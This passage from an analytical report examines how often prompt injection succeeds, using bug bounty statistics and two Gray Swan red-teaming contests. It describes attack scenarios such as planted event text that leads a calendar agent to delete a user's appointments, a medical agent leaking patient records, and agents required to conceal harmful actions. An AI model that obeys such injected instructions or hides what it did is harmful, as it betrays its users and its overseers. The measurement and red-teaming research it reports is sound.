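Researchers also move to new programs. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne with data up to February 2016. Most had a burst of rewarded findings within weeks of launch, followed by a long decline. On average, the rate of findings fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On this curve, a program that received 50 valid reports in its first week would receive about 20 in its tenth and 10 in its fifty-second. But Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and the rate for the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

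The decline is much steeper for individual researchers. The fitted curve implies that for every 100 people who found a first flaw in a given program, only one or two found a tenth. Rewards grew with each find, but not enough to offset the falling chance of success. Maillart and colleagues estimate that a researcher's expected payoff within one program falls as k^−0.45, where k is the number of flaws the researcher has found, so the expected payoff for the tenth find is about 35% of that for the first. Across all programs, the expected payoff rises slowly, as k^0.19. Researchers therefore have a financial incentive to find the easier flaws in one program and then move to the next.

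A separate regression on monthly report counts supports this. In its simplest version, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. The data do not include hours worked, so the falling chance of another find combines researchers who kept searching and found nothing more with those who stopped searching.

A new AI assistant or browser agent attracts researchers because its easy flaws are still unreported, only the first person to report each flaw gets paid, and published attacks on similar products give them a place to start. A burst of injection reports should follow even if the product is no weaker than its older competitors. If reports later decline, the company may have fixed the flaws, or researchers may have moved to a newer product.

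Google's experience in 2025 fits this pattern. Reports increased after Google added AI products to one of the two comparison programs, and Wang and colleagues found that most of the additional high-merit flaws were in those products. New AI products may also have more flaws than mature ones, and report counts cannot separate that explanation from the extra attention.

Attention to AI has also grown across the industry. HackerOne said in its 2025 report that the number of surveyed researchers who focus on AI systems had doubled since 2024. A larger survey could account for part of that increase, but more attention by itself would raise the number of reports of AI flaws.

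### More reports and a smaller valid share in 2026

AI tools have recently made searching for flaws and writing them up take much less human time. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, an automated tool that had reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard and reported 285 vulnerabilities. XBOW checks its findings with conventional programs because its developers do not trust a language model's report of a flaw. Many people who use AI tools check their findings less carefully.

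Some researchers were already using AI in late 2025, though in *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne's vice president of operations dates the start of the surge to February 2026 and calls the time before it a "human-only submission era". At Wordfence, a security company that runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress software, researchers said they had used AI for 16% of reports in the first full week of tracking, in late 2025, and for about 66% by spring (*The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*, 2026). The true shares could be higher because researchers reported their own AI use.

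Valid reports have grown more slowly than submissions. In Help Net Security's November 2026 interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, chief executive Kara Sprague says that submissions have grown 2.8-fold since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9-fold. The share of submissions that are valid has therefore fallen to about 68% of its January 2025 level (1.9/2.8).

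Sprague had given a different account in the spring. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, she said reports had risen 76% in a year and the share that turned into valid findings "has held steady". HackerOne made the same claim in April, putting the share of findings confirmed as exploitable at about 25%. Both accounts can be right if the share fell after March, while submissions kept climbing. Lee reports that the third quarter had 130% more submissions than a year earlier and 22% more than the second quarter.

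Delay may explain some of the fall. Sprague says a growing share of submissions is waiting for more information or for a company's decision, and those reports count as submissions but not yet as valid. For delay to explain the whole drop, about 32% of current submissions would have to be waiting, on top of any normal backlog, and prove valid as often as earlier ones did. That is unlikely, because she also says most of the other reports are duplicates, out of scope, spam or merely informative. In a November update, Lee describes the ratio of useful reports to noise as improving, which would fit a share of valid reports that reached its low in mid-year and has since partly recovered.

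The share of reports accepted also fell on another platform, Standoff Bug Bounty. In the first nine months of 2026 it received 18,400 reports and accepted 4,700, or 26%, according to *Баги от ума*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It accepted 3,200 in the same months of 2025 and received about 8,100 in that whole year, so the accepted share for those nine months was at least 39%. The 2026 share is therefore at most 65% of the 2025 share, close to the 68% implied by Sprague's figures.

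The share of reports that were valid fell because people submitted many more weak or duplicate ones. The number of valid reports still nearly doubled, perhaps because better tools helped researchers find existing flaws.

The surge may also change the mix of flaws in bounty data. Sprague says AI tools are good at finding large numbers of familiar kinds of flaws. Lee reports especially high submission rates for programs that cover open-source code, where several people run similar scanners on the same files. If ordinary code flaws account for most of the growth, prompt injection could become a smaller share of valid reports even as the number of injection reports rises.

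### Programs that restricted or ended rewards

Companies have responded by making reports harder to submit or less profitable. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before they submit to a paid program. Its AI agents handle close to half of all reports and close those that appear to be spam, duplicates or otherwise clearly invalid. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple cases, and that a person reviews any closed report if the researcher comments on it. An injection that works only some of the time could be difficult for the agents to assess.

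The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, still accept bug reports but stopped paying for them at the end of January 2026, just before the surge that Lee describes. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes their notice of the change. Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop* quotes their reason, which is that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

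GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty but tightened the rules. In *Raising the bar*, it asks for a working demonstration of real harm and replaces cash with branded merchandise for low-risk findings. It also describes prompt injection through content that "the user chose to feed to an AI tool" as generally the user's responsibility. If a developer asks an assistant to analyse a stranger's code and an indirect injection succeeds, a report of it would usually not qualify. This position is reasonable when someone runs unknown code, since running it means trusting it, but weaker when someone asks an assistant to read the code, often to find out whether it can be trusted.

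Google paused its bounty for open-source software in early October 2026. Kommersant quotes the company as blaming a sharp rise in automated reports, most of them invalid. The bounty was the other comparison program in the study by Wang and colleagues, so a later study could no longer use it as a stable baseline.

Intel stopped paying for vulnerability reports in September. Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* quotes the replacement program's description as "a responsible disclosure program without bounties". Intel gave no reason, and Phoronix guesses that AI-generated reports were to blame. The old program paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* notes that the program produced 105 of the 231 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (45%) that Intel addressed in 2020. Intel could lose many such reports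 if researchers now look elsewhere.

Some programs have started to charge for reports. Ng describes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* how the team behind Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, requires researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if the report turns out to be a duplicate. A fee like this discourages spammers, but also honest researchers who are unsure whether their report will be accepted. With a $100 fee and a $500 award, for example, anyone who puts the chance of acceptance below 20% would expect to lose money. Researchers with borderline prompt injections would often be in that position.

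None of these changes was a response to prompt injection alone, and curl and Intel's hardware are not typical AI products. But the same researchers and platforms handle injection reports, so the 2026 counts also reflect new identity checks, automatic closures and lower rewards.

### Flaws that never reach a count

Researchers also don't report everything they find. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, bounty hunters rated slow or missing replies as the biggest challenge of their work, followed by decisions they disagreed with, such as a lowered severity rating. Two of the 24 interviewees said they might not report a potential flaw, to avoid an argument about scope. Six would consider only programs that promised not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules.

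A bad experience with one company can also lead a researcher to spend the next few months testing another company's products. Microsoft usually won't pay for a flaw in Google's assistant, but the researcher can stop testing Google's assistant and start testing Microsoft's. Google's count of reported flaws would then fall and Microsoft's would rise.

The survey probably understates how much goes unreported. Akgul and colleagues recruited most of the 159 raters by contacting people who had recently published a bug report, so they would have missed many who gave up on bounties or never reported anything. Their fieldwork also began in 2019, before companies sold assistants built on large language models.

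Outsiders cannot see many of the findings that researchers report. Private programs admit only invited researchers, usually people with a record of valid reports, and a platform may include their findings in its totals without revealing what they were. Even among public programs, Maillart and colleagues could study only 35 because another 45 did not publish details of their rewards.

Confidentiality terms can keep a finding secret after the company has accepted it. Intel's paid program, since suspended, required participants to get Intel's written consent before discussing a vulnerability with anyone the company had not authorised. A researcher under such terms could find an attack that works on several companies' products and be unable to warn the other companies or publish a success rate.

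Other researchers publish without waiting for a company's approval. One published an attack on YouTube's Ask Studio after Google declined the report. Attacks that make a good story are more likely to be published than the many failed attempts and minor successes, which a success rate would also need to include.

Criminals have the strongest reason to stay silent about an injection, because it is worth most to them while the company does not know about it. Some researchers may also be tempted to exploit flaws instead of reporting them. One interviewee told Akgul and colleagues that this becomes more attractive when programs are frustrating to deal with. Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy attacks for resale offer far more than bounty programs, often by orders of magnitude, but only for a narrow set of flaws. Whether or not brokers want prompt injections, an attacker who can use one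 to steal a company's email does not need to sell it.

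## What HackerOne's published counts show

A bounty platform handles reports for many companies, so its totals depend less on any one company's rules than a single program's count does. The best-known platform figure on prompt injection is the 540% rise that HackerOne announced in 2025. HackerOne's 2026 annual report is hard to reconcile with the 2025 edition.

### The 2025 figures

HackerOne's 2025 report covers July 2024 to June 2025 and more than 1,950 customer programs. Customers accepted about 84,900 reports of flaws of every kind, 7% more than the year before. Valid reports of AI flaws rose 210%, and valid reports of prompt injection rose 540%.

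The report does not give the number of prompt injection reports. Its chart of AI flaws by category shows only percentage changes. Another table gives exact counts for 13 older kinds of flaw, such as 13,197 for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in other visitors' browsers. An increase of 540% could be a rise from 5 reports to 32 or from 500 to 3,200, and a few active researchers could produce the smaller rise on their own.

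Knowles (2025) reports in *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* that HackerOne's customers paid more than $2.1 million for AI flaws during the year, about 2.6% of the $81 million they paid in total. The average bounty on the platform was $1,090. If AI flaws earned that average, customers paid for about 1,900 reports of them.

That estimate may be too high, because HackerOne reports that total rewards for AI flaws rose 339%, faster than the number of reports. The average reward per AI report therefore rose about 42% (4.39/3.1), while the platform's overall average rose 4%. If AI flaws earned the platform average in the earlier year instead, the 2025 total would be about 1,400 reports. Valid reports that earned nothing would raise either figure. On these assumptions, AI flaws made up roughly 2% of all valid reports.

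Only some of these reports were prompt injections. For every 100 valid AI reports in the earlier year, there were 310 in the later one. HackerOne classes 65% of that increase of 210, or about 137 reports, as AI security issues, which include prompt injection. If no other kind of security report declined, injection reports grew by at most 137. Since they grew by 540%, they rose from at most 25 to at most 162, about half of the 310. Half of 1,400 to 1,900 reports is 700 to 950, so HackerOne probably received no more than about 1,000 valid injection reports in the later year, and possibly far fewer.

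### Adjusting for the number of programs

More companies also invited reports of AI flaws. HackerOne counted 1,121 programs with AI in 2025, up 270%, which implies about 303 the year before. Dividing the growth in reports by the growth in programs gives a different picture:

- All AI reports per program: 3.1/3.7 = 0.84, a fall of 16%.
- Injection reports per program: 6.4/3.7 = 1.73, a rise of about 70%.

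Most of the 540% increase therefore matches the growth in the number of programs. The rest could mean that products became easier to attack, but it could also reflect changes in what researchers and companies did. In HackerOne's survey, the share of researchers who focus on AI rose from 9% to 19%, and 82% said they were developing skills in prompt injection. Companies had also connected AI to more of their products' functions, and a program counts only once however many AI features it covers. On a panel that HackerOne hosted, the bounty hunter Justin Gardner said such integration had "skyrocketed in the past year" and that many of the actual vulnerabilities probably came from it.

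HackerOne's own data suggest that scope and rewards affect the count. Programs that had updated their scope in the last six months received more than four times as many submissions as programs whose last update was over 18 months old. Adding an AI product is a scope update, so some of the new reports may come from the attention that an update attracts. HackerOne also examined 68 cases in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%. Valid reports fell by an average of 22% in the 12 weeks after the cut, compared with the 12 weeks before. There was no comparison group, so reports may already have been declining, but the result is consistent with the response to higher rewards at Google. The average reward for AI flaws went up, which would tend to increase reports.

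The number of programs is a questionable denominator. HackerOne's press release describes the 1,121 as programs that "included AI in scope". The full report and Williams's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, an article on HackerOne's blog, count programs that had AI in scope or received a valid AI report. Under this broader definition, a company that never mentioned AI in its rules is counted once it accepts one AI report, so the denominator depends partly on the numerator.

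A made-up example shows how this can distort the adjustment. Suppose 100 programs have AI in scope in both years. In the first year they receive 100 AI reports, and no other program receives any. In the second year they receive 200 reports, and 300 programs without AI in scope receive one each. Total reports rise from 100 to 500 and counted programs from 100 to 400, so reports per program rise by only 25%, even though the programs with AI in scope receive twice as many as before.

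A program that qualifies through a single report lowers the average number of AI reports per program if that average is above one. The average was about 1.2 to 1.7 across the 1,121 programs if HackerOne's customers accepted 1,400 to 1,900 AI reports. The 16% fall in AI reports per program may therefore be an artefact of the definition.

Knowles describes the 1,121 differently again, as new AI assets, up 73%. An asset is a single target, such as an app or a website, and one program can cover many. The 73% looks like a misreading of the same data. The number of programs rose by 818, from 303 to 1,121, and 818 is 73% of 1,121. The 73% is therefore probably the share of the 2025 total that was new, which someone then described as an increase. If the number of assets had really grown by only 73%, injection reports per asset would have risen 3.7 times.

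Other figures differ between versions of the 2025 findings. The share of surveyed customers who had become more worried about AI risks is 78% in the report, 79% in Knowles's article and 72% on the report's web page, HackerOne's *Securing AI in the age of autonomy* (2025). These differences are small and do not affect the injection figures, but they are a reason to check any HackerOne number against the full report.

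### The 2026 report and the missing second year

The next edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. HackerOne (2026) counts 92,194 valid reports of all kinds, about 9% more than the year before, and $89.1 million in bounties. Its summary puts the growth in valid AI reports at 222% over two years. It also gives two-year growth for three categories:

- system prompt leakage, up 557%
- misinformation, up 455%
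- improper output handling, in which software passes on a model's output without checking it, up 264%.

The summary gives no figure for prompt injection, the category that led the previous year's announcement.

If growth was 210% in one year and 222% over two, there was very little growth in the other year. The figures for the number of programs are even harder to reconcile. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Help Net Security that the number of programs with AI assets in scope had doubled in two years, but according to the 2025 report, it rose 3.7-fold in one year.

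| Measure | After one year (2025 edition) | After two years (2026 figures) | Implied change in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | 3.1 times | 3.22 times | +4% |
| Programs with AI | 3.7 times | about 2 times | −46% |
| Valid prompt-injection reports | 6.4 times | not in the summary | unknown |

The broader definition used in 2025 is a better explanation for the drop, because it is very unlikely that almost half of the programs dropped AI in a single year. If both figures start from the same year, we can estimate how much the definition mattered. At most 303 programs had AI in scope in 2024, so at most about 606 did in 2026. Unless the number peaked in between, no more than about 606 of the 1,121 programs in the 2025 count had AI in scope. The other 515 or so, at least 46% of the total, would have been counted only because they had accepted an AI report.

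Whether AI reports per program rose or fell depends on the definition used. They fell 16% in one year with the 2025 denominator, but rose 61% in two years with the figure Sprague gave (3.22/2 = 1.61).

The near-zero growth in AI reports is harder to explain. It could be real, since some companies narrowed their rules during the year and researchers may have turned to other work. HackerOne says reports of flaws in source code tripled in the same year, so AI tools may have drawn researchers toward code. But companies were still adding AI to their products, and if growth really was that low, AI reports grew more slowly than valid reports as a whole.

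HackerOne may instead have changed which reports it counts as AI reports. If it relabelled older reports under new rules, the 2024 baseline would rise and the two-year growth would shrink. For example, if AI reports grew by 50% in the second year, the two-year total would be 4.65 times the original baseline (3.1 × 1.5). Relabelling that raised the baseline by 44% would reduce that multiple to the published 3.22.

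HackerOne's 2024 report covered about 15 months and the two later editions cover 12 each, which could also matter. The 2025 report does not specify which months its 2024 figures cover. If it compared 12 months with 15, AI reports per month grew more than 3.1-fold. The second year would then look even weaker by comparison, so the difference in months would not explain its weakness.

### Reports that change category

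The two editions also sort AI flaws into different categories. The 2025 edition uses an older version of OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models. The three categories in the 2026 summary match names in the newer list, which HackerOne reproduces in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*. The older list had no separate category for system prompt leakage or misinformation.

If a researcher persuaded a shop's chatbot to print its hidden instructions, HackerOne's staff could reasonably have classified the report under the older list by its method, as prompt injection, or by its result, as disclosure of sensitive information. The newer list has a separate category for this case. If staff moved such reports from prompt injection into that category, the injection count would fall even if researchers kept finding the same flaws.

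This might have happened on a large scale. If the three categories in the summary were the fastest-growing ones, prompt injection reports grew by less than 264% over two years. They had already grown by 540% in the first year, so they would have fallen by at least 43% in the second. But HackerOne does not describe the three as the fastest-growing, and may have chosen them because they were new. Moving reports between AI categories also cannot explain why the AI total barely grew, since relabelled reports still count towards that total.

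HackerOne has acknowledged a similar effect elsewhere in its data. Its 2025 report attributes a fall in "improper authorization" flaws and a rise in two related categories to more precise labelling. The published counts show that improper authorization fell by about 115 reports while the other two categories together gained about 2,700, so relabelling from that one category can account for only a small part of the rise. Checking prompt injection the same way would require counts for it too.

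The categories may soon change again. OWASP's 2026 list uses a wider definition of the attack surface for prompt injection, according to the security company Akamai. If HackerOne adopts that definition, its prompt injection count could rise in the next edition for that reason alone.

### The 540% figure as a sales argument

In March 2026, HackerOne launched Agentic Prompt Injection Testing, a service that runs automated attacks against customers' live AI applications. In the announcement (HackerOne, 2026), the company cites the 540% increase as evidence that customers need the service but does not mention that the data ended in June 2025. The headline also applies the 540% to "AI vulnerabilities" in general, although HackerOne's figure for those was 210%.

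HackerOne sells protection against the problem it measures, so it has a reason to promote its most alarming number. The number may still be correct, but this incentive makes the missing count more important, because a percentage increase can sound dramatic whether the baseline was 5 or 150.

### Counts from other companies

Other security companies publish figures on AI flaws, but none of the following can be set beside HackerOne's.

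Synack (2026), which hires vetted researchers to test its customers' systems, analysed more than 11,000 vulnerabilities from 2025. Its AI and language-model testing assignments rose 120%. That figure measures testing effort, which HackerOne's figures do not, but Synack did not report in its announcement how many prompt injections the assignments found. It classed 40.6% of all findings as "injection", but that almost certainly means the traditional kind, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query or code into a web page, rather than prompt injection.

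Edgescan's *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection* draws on thousands of penetration tests and security assessments from 2025. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into its systems. Prompt injection ranked among the ten most common critical and high-severity findings on internal company systems. Bounty hunters' choice of targets cannot explain this ranking, because customers order the tests and pay for them whether or not they find a flaw. But the ranking depends on how common other flaws are, and the announcement does not include the number of AI applications tested. Edgescan would need that number to publish the share of tested applications that had an injection flaw.

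Edgescan also says that jailbreaks make up 8% of the complex critical vulnerabilities its experts found. Because this is a share of the vulnerabilities found, it doesn't measure how often jailbreaks work.

Bugcrowd (2026) surveyed and interviewed more than 2,000 people for its report on hackers. The announcement describes their opinions and working habits but includes no count of injection reports. However, 65% said they had chosen not to disclose a vulnerability because there was no clear way to report it, so such counts may miss some of the vulnerabilities hackers find.

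Google's total of AI reports and Microsoft's award classes for Copilot do not separate prompt injection from other issues either. Microsoft's Copilot program also excludes most system prompt leakage, a category in HackerOne's 2026 summary.

### From counted flaws to successful attacks

HackerOne's counts are good evidence that prompt injection works against live products at many companies. Each valid report means that a customer accepted a flaw in its own system, and Edgescan's testers found the same kind of flaw using a different method. The true number of vulnerable products is probably higher than any count, because flaws in untested systems rarely appear in any company's totals. In another survey from March 2026, HackerOne (2026) found that only 66% of organisations formally test at least 61% of their AI systems.

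These counts can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody recorded the failed attempts. At the rough ceiling of 1,000 valid injection reports in a year, researchers would have had one accepted report per 100 attempts if they made 100,000 attempts, or one per 10,000 if they made 10 million. Even knowing the true number of attempts would not be enough to calculate an ordinary attack success rate, since a researcher may succeed many times with one flaw and report it once.

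The growth figure has the same limitation. If attempts rose 6.4-fold, as valid reports did, the number of valid reports per attempt stayed the same. If attempts rose tenfold, that number fell by 36%, and if they only tripled, it more than doubled. The share of researchers who focus on AI roughly doubled, but AI tools may also have let each of them try far more attacks, so any of these is possible.

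HackerOne described roughly 25% of findings as confirmed exploitable. That figure is a share of submissions and covers flaws of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often prompt injection attempts succeed. If a researcher tries 200 planted instructions and reports the only one that works, HackerOne can confirm 100% of that researcher's submissions even though only 0.5% of the attempts worked.

HackerOne's automated testing service could provide better data, because software can log every attack it makes, including the failures. The launch announcement contains no such results. A published rate would still cover only customers who pay for testing, but readers could at least see how many applications the service attacked, how many attempts it made on each, and how many of the applications proved vulnerable.

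## Public attack competitions

Unlike bounty programs, public competitions record failed attempts. The organisers run the AI agents on their own website, so they can log every attack, the model it targeted and whether it worked. They also tell contestants in advance which harmful action will count as success, whereas a bounty hunter and a company may disagree about whether a finding is a flaw.

A competition's success rate still depends on which models, scenarios and prizes the organisers choose, and on which of these the contestants decide are worth their time.

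### Gray Swan's 2025 challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

Each scenario gave the agent a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one direct scenario, the contestant chatted with a medical clerk agent and tried to obtain another patient's records. In an indirect one, the contestant tried to write a description of a local event that would make a calendar assistant reading it delete all its user's appointments for the year. In some scenarios, the contestant only had to get the agent to produce forbidden text, such as copyrighted lyrics, so the results include attacks that many bounty programs would class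 as jailbreaks.

Dividing successes by attempts gives an attack success rate of about 3.4%. The paper's table gives 12.7% because the organisers divided by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. If both rates count the same successes, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 attempts each. This estimate is rough because the table may weight all models equally, regardless of how many sessions each had.

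Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions (36.8% against 4.2%) and narrower for forbidden content (15.9% against 4.8%). Models may resist a prohibited request more when it comes from a user than when it appears in a tool result. But the paper's direct and indirect scenarios also have different goals, which could explain part of the gap. The overall rate depends on the mix of direct and indirect attacks. The published figures imply that indirect attacks made up about a third of the total, and an even split would have raised the overall rate to 16.4%.

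Contestants achieved every target behaviour on every model. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 combinations, which received about 1,860 attempts each on average. None of these models was immune to a crowd making that many attempts, but the result doesn't show how many attempts the hardest combinations took.

Gray Swan added OpenAI's model o3 late in the challenge, which may have inflated its attack success rate, according to the paper. Suppose contestants make 900 failed attempts on one model while developing an attack that works half the time. They then use the attack 100 times on that model and 100 times on a newly added model that is equally vulnerable. The attack success rate would be 5% for the first model (50 of 1,000 attempts) and 50% for the new one (50 of 100).

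Errors in judging could also have raised the rates. Automated checks, language models or both decided whether an attack had succeeded. Contestants could appeal against a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Nobody had a reason to appeal against a mistaken success, so appeals could only add to the count. The organisers later found some mistaken successes. In one scenario the agent's rules forbade it to write French, and a contestant got credit by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Contests encourage such errors, because contestants earn as much by exploiting a weakness in the judge as by exploiting one in the agent.

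### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a second Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which lasted three weeks and covered only indirect injection. The table compares it with the 2025 challenge.

| | Agent Red Teaming challenge (2025) | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
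| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 counted |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Rate with the other denominator | 12.7% of sessions | 12.8% of submissions |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The two contests have almost the same rates, but this is probably a coincidence rather than a sign that models made no progress in between. The 12.7% and the 12.8% have different denominators. One is a share of sessions, which are periods of interaction with an agent, and the other is a share of submissions, which contestants made only when an attack already looked promising. The rates per attempt are not comparable either. The 2025 contest included direct attacks, which lowered its rate because they succeeded less often, and the later contest usually required the agent to hide what it had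 done, which lowered its rate too.

Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario, with a 0.5% ASR, and broke 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, so the model's weaknesses were concentrated in some of them. The 35% also reflects limited effort, since the average combination of model and scenario in 2025 received almost six times as many attempts. With more attempts, contestants might have broken some of the remaining 24 scenarios. They broke every scenario they tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1.

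Successes against each model rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. Nobody fixed the models during the contest, and a slightly reworded copy of a working attack counted as another success, so the steady rise doesn't mean that contestants kept finding new weaknesses at the same pace. In a bounty program, by contrast, findings usually become less frequent after the launch, because companies fix flaws and pay only for the first report of each.

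### Why replayed attacks succeed more often

Gray Swan turned the successful attacks from both contests into benchmarks, which it replays against other models. AI developers quote scores on Gray Swan's tests in their reports. These scores can be far higher than the contest rates. The organisers replayed the 2025 benchmark's 4,700 attacks on 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when one attack was replayed per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten.

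The main reason is selection. Every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model, whereas the contest rate includes all the attempts that failed. Suppose the attacks in a contest have different chances of success, with an average of m and a variance of v. If the organisers keep only the attacks that succeeded and try each of them once more on the same model, the expected success rate is

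m + v/m

If every attack has the same 3.2% chance of success, the attacks that worked on the first try were just lucky, and they will work only 3.2% of the time on a second try. If 5% of attacks work 64% of the time and the rest never work, the average is still 3.2%, but the attacks that worked on the first try will work 64% of the time on a second.

The Arena's results are much closer to the second case. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 winning attacks, and those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. Most successes against these models therefore came from fairly reliable attacks rather than luck. Criminals can copy an attack that already works, so the chance that a copied attack succeeds against a deployed system may be 50% or more even if the contest's ASR was 0.5%.

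A replay score also depends on which models the attacks were found on. The benchmark's 44 attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those found on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the benchmark's attacks were found on weaker models, because those models yielded more successful attacks to choose from. Of all the replayed attacks, 2.5%, or about 67, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. At least a third of those successes probably came from the 44 attacks originally found on it, although they make up less than 2% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 would score much worse on a benchmark with more attacks found on strong models.

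Models that took part in the contest have another disadvantage in replays, because some of the attacks were made for them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not take part, and 16% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did. The disadvantage cannot explain the whole difference. Contestants had found 344 of the 2,679 attacks while targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the others must have worked too.

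Replay scores become harder to interpret as a benchmark ages. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models so that it could improve the models. A later model may resist those attacks because its developer trained it on them, but still be vulnerable to new ones. Dziemian and colleagues therefore plan to run a new contest every quarter, with new scenarios and current models.

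### How the contests differ from real attacks

Contestants in the Arena knew the exact action they had to trigger, and they could read the conversation and see which tools the agent had used. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant has to guess most of this.

The agents also had less protection than many products. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off any filters that normally scan their models' traffic, so the rates describe models without those safeguards. Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to attack, but there is little evidence for this. The replayed attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K2 30% of the time with extended reasoning and 35% without it, and in Anthropic's own tests, extended reasoning sometimes made attacks more successful and sometimes less.

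Simulated tools may also have raised the rates. In many scenarios where agents used tools such as email or shopping software, a language model made up the tools' responses. The coding scenarios used real software projects and conversations based on records of coding sessions. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts in the tool scenarios and 2.51% in the coding scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that realism explains the lower rate, perhaps because the conversations resembled those in the models' safety training. The coding goals may also have been harder to achieve.

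Other rules made the contest harder than a real attack. The agent had only one turn to carry out the action, so contestants could not build up to it over several messages. They also had to put their text in a fixed place, while a real attacker can try an email, a shared document and a calendar invitation.

Most scenarios also required concealment, which lowered the ASR of some models more than others. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its reply passed the checks for concealment and similar criteria only 23.7% of the time. Its published ASR of 0.5% therefore implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published ASR is 8.5% and the implied rate of harmful actions is about 16%. Gemini's ASR is thus 17 times Claude's, but its rate of harmful actions is only about 8 times as high.

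Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single turn rather than real-world frequencies. The contestants' extra information should make their rates higher than those of equally skilled attackers without it, but the average still includes many poor attempts. An attacker who already has one of the reliable attacks can do far better, so the 0.5% average rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is not an upper bound on what a skilled person can achieve.

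### A few skilled contestants and interested sponsors

About 50 of the Arena's 464 participants accounted for roughly 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. The results therefore mostly reflect what these 50 people tried, and another 50 might have produced quite different rates. The paper's confidence intervals are very narrow, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for the tool scenarios, but they would be wider if they allowed for the small number of active contestants.

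The attacks that transferred most widely came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. One person wrote all the attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote an entire group, and nine people contributed to the fifth. If those four people had not entered, the contest might have missed most of its universal attacks. One of the general attacks from the 2025 challenge worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with only the request changed.

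Prizes influence what contestants work on. The 2025 challenge rewarded the total number of successes, speed and the first success against a target. Rewarding volume encourages contestants to reuse an attack wherever it works, which raises the ASR, while rewarding first successes leads them to the hardest targets, where more failures lower the ASR. Changing the split between these prizes could change the ASR even with the same models and contestants.

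The prizes were also modest. Both pools come to about $86 per participant, although the best contestants earned more. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a single serious flaw in Copilot, so someone who knows an unusually powerful attack on a real product may prefer to save it for a bounty. A criminal has no reason to enter.

Companies whose models were attacked helped pay for both contests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the 2025 challenge with the UK AI Security Institute. The Arena's paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British and American governments' AI institutes. Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, and attacks on its models had some of the lowest success rates. Meta helped develop the scenarios.

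This involvement is a reason for caution, but there is no sign that it decided the ranking. Contestants saw random names instead of the models' real ones, and in most scenarios software checked whether the harmful action had taken place. Meta and Amazon also helped with the scenarios, yet their models were among the more vulnerable in the replays. A subtler influence is harder to rule out, because developers tend to suggest scenarios based on dangers they already know about and may have trained their models to resist.

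### Published defences and adaptive attackers

Both Gray Swan contests tested models with few added protections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Those results usually came from static tests, which replay a fixed set of known attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defences with automated methods and a public contest.

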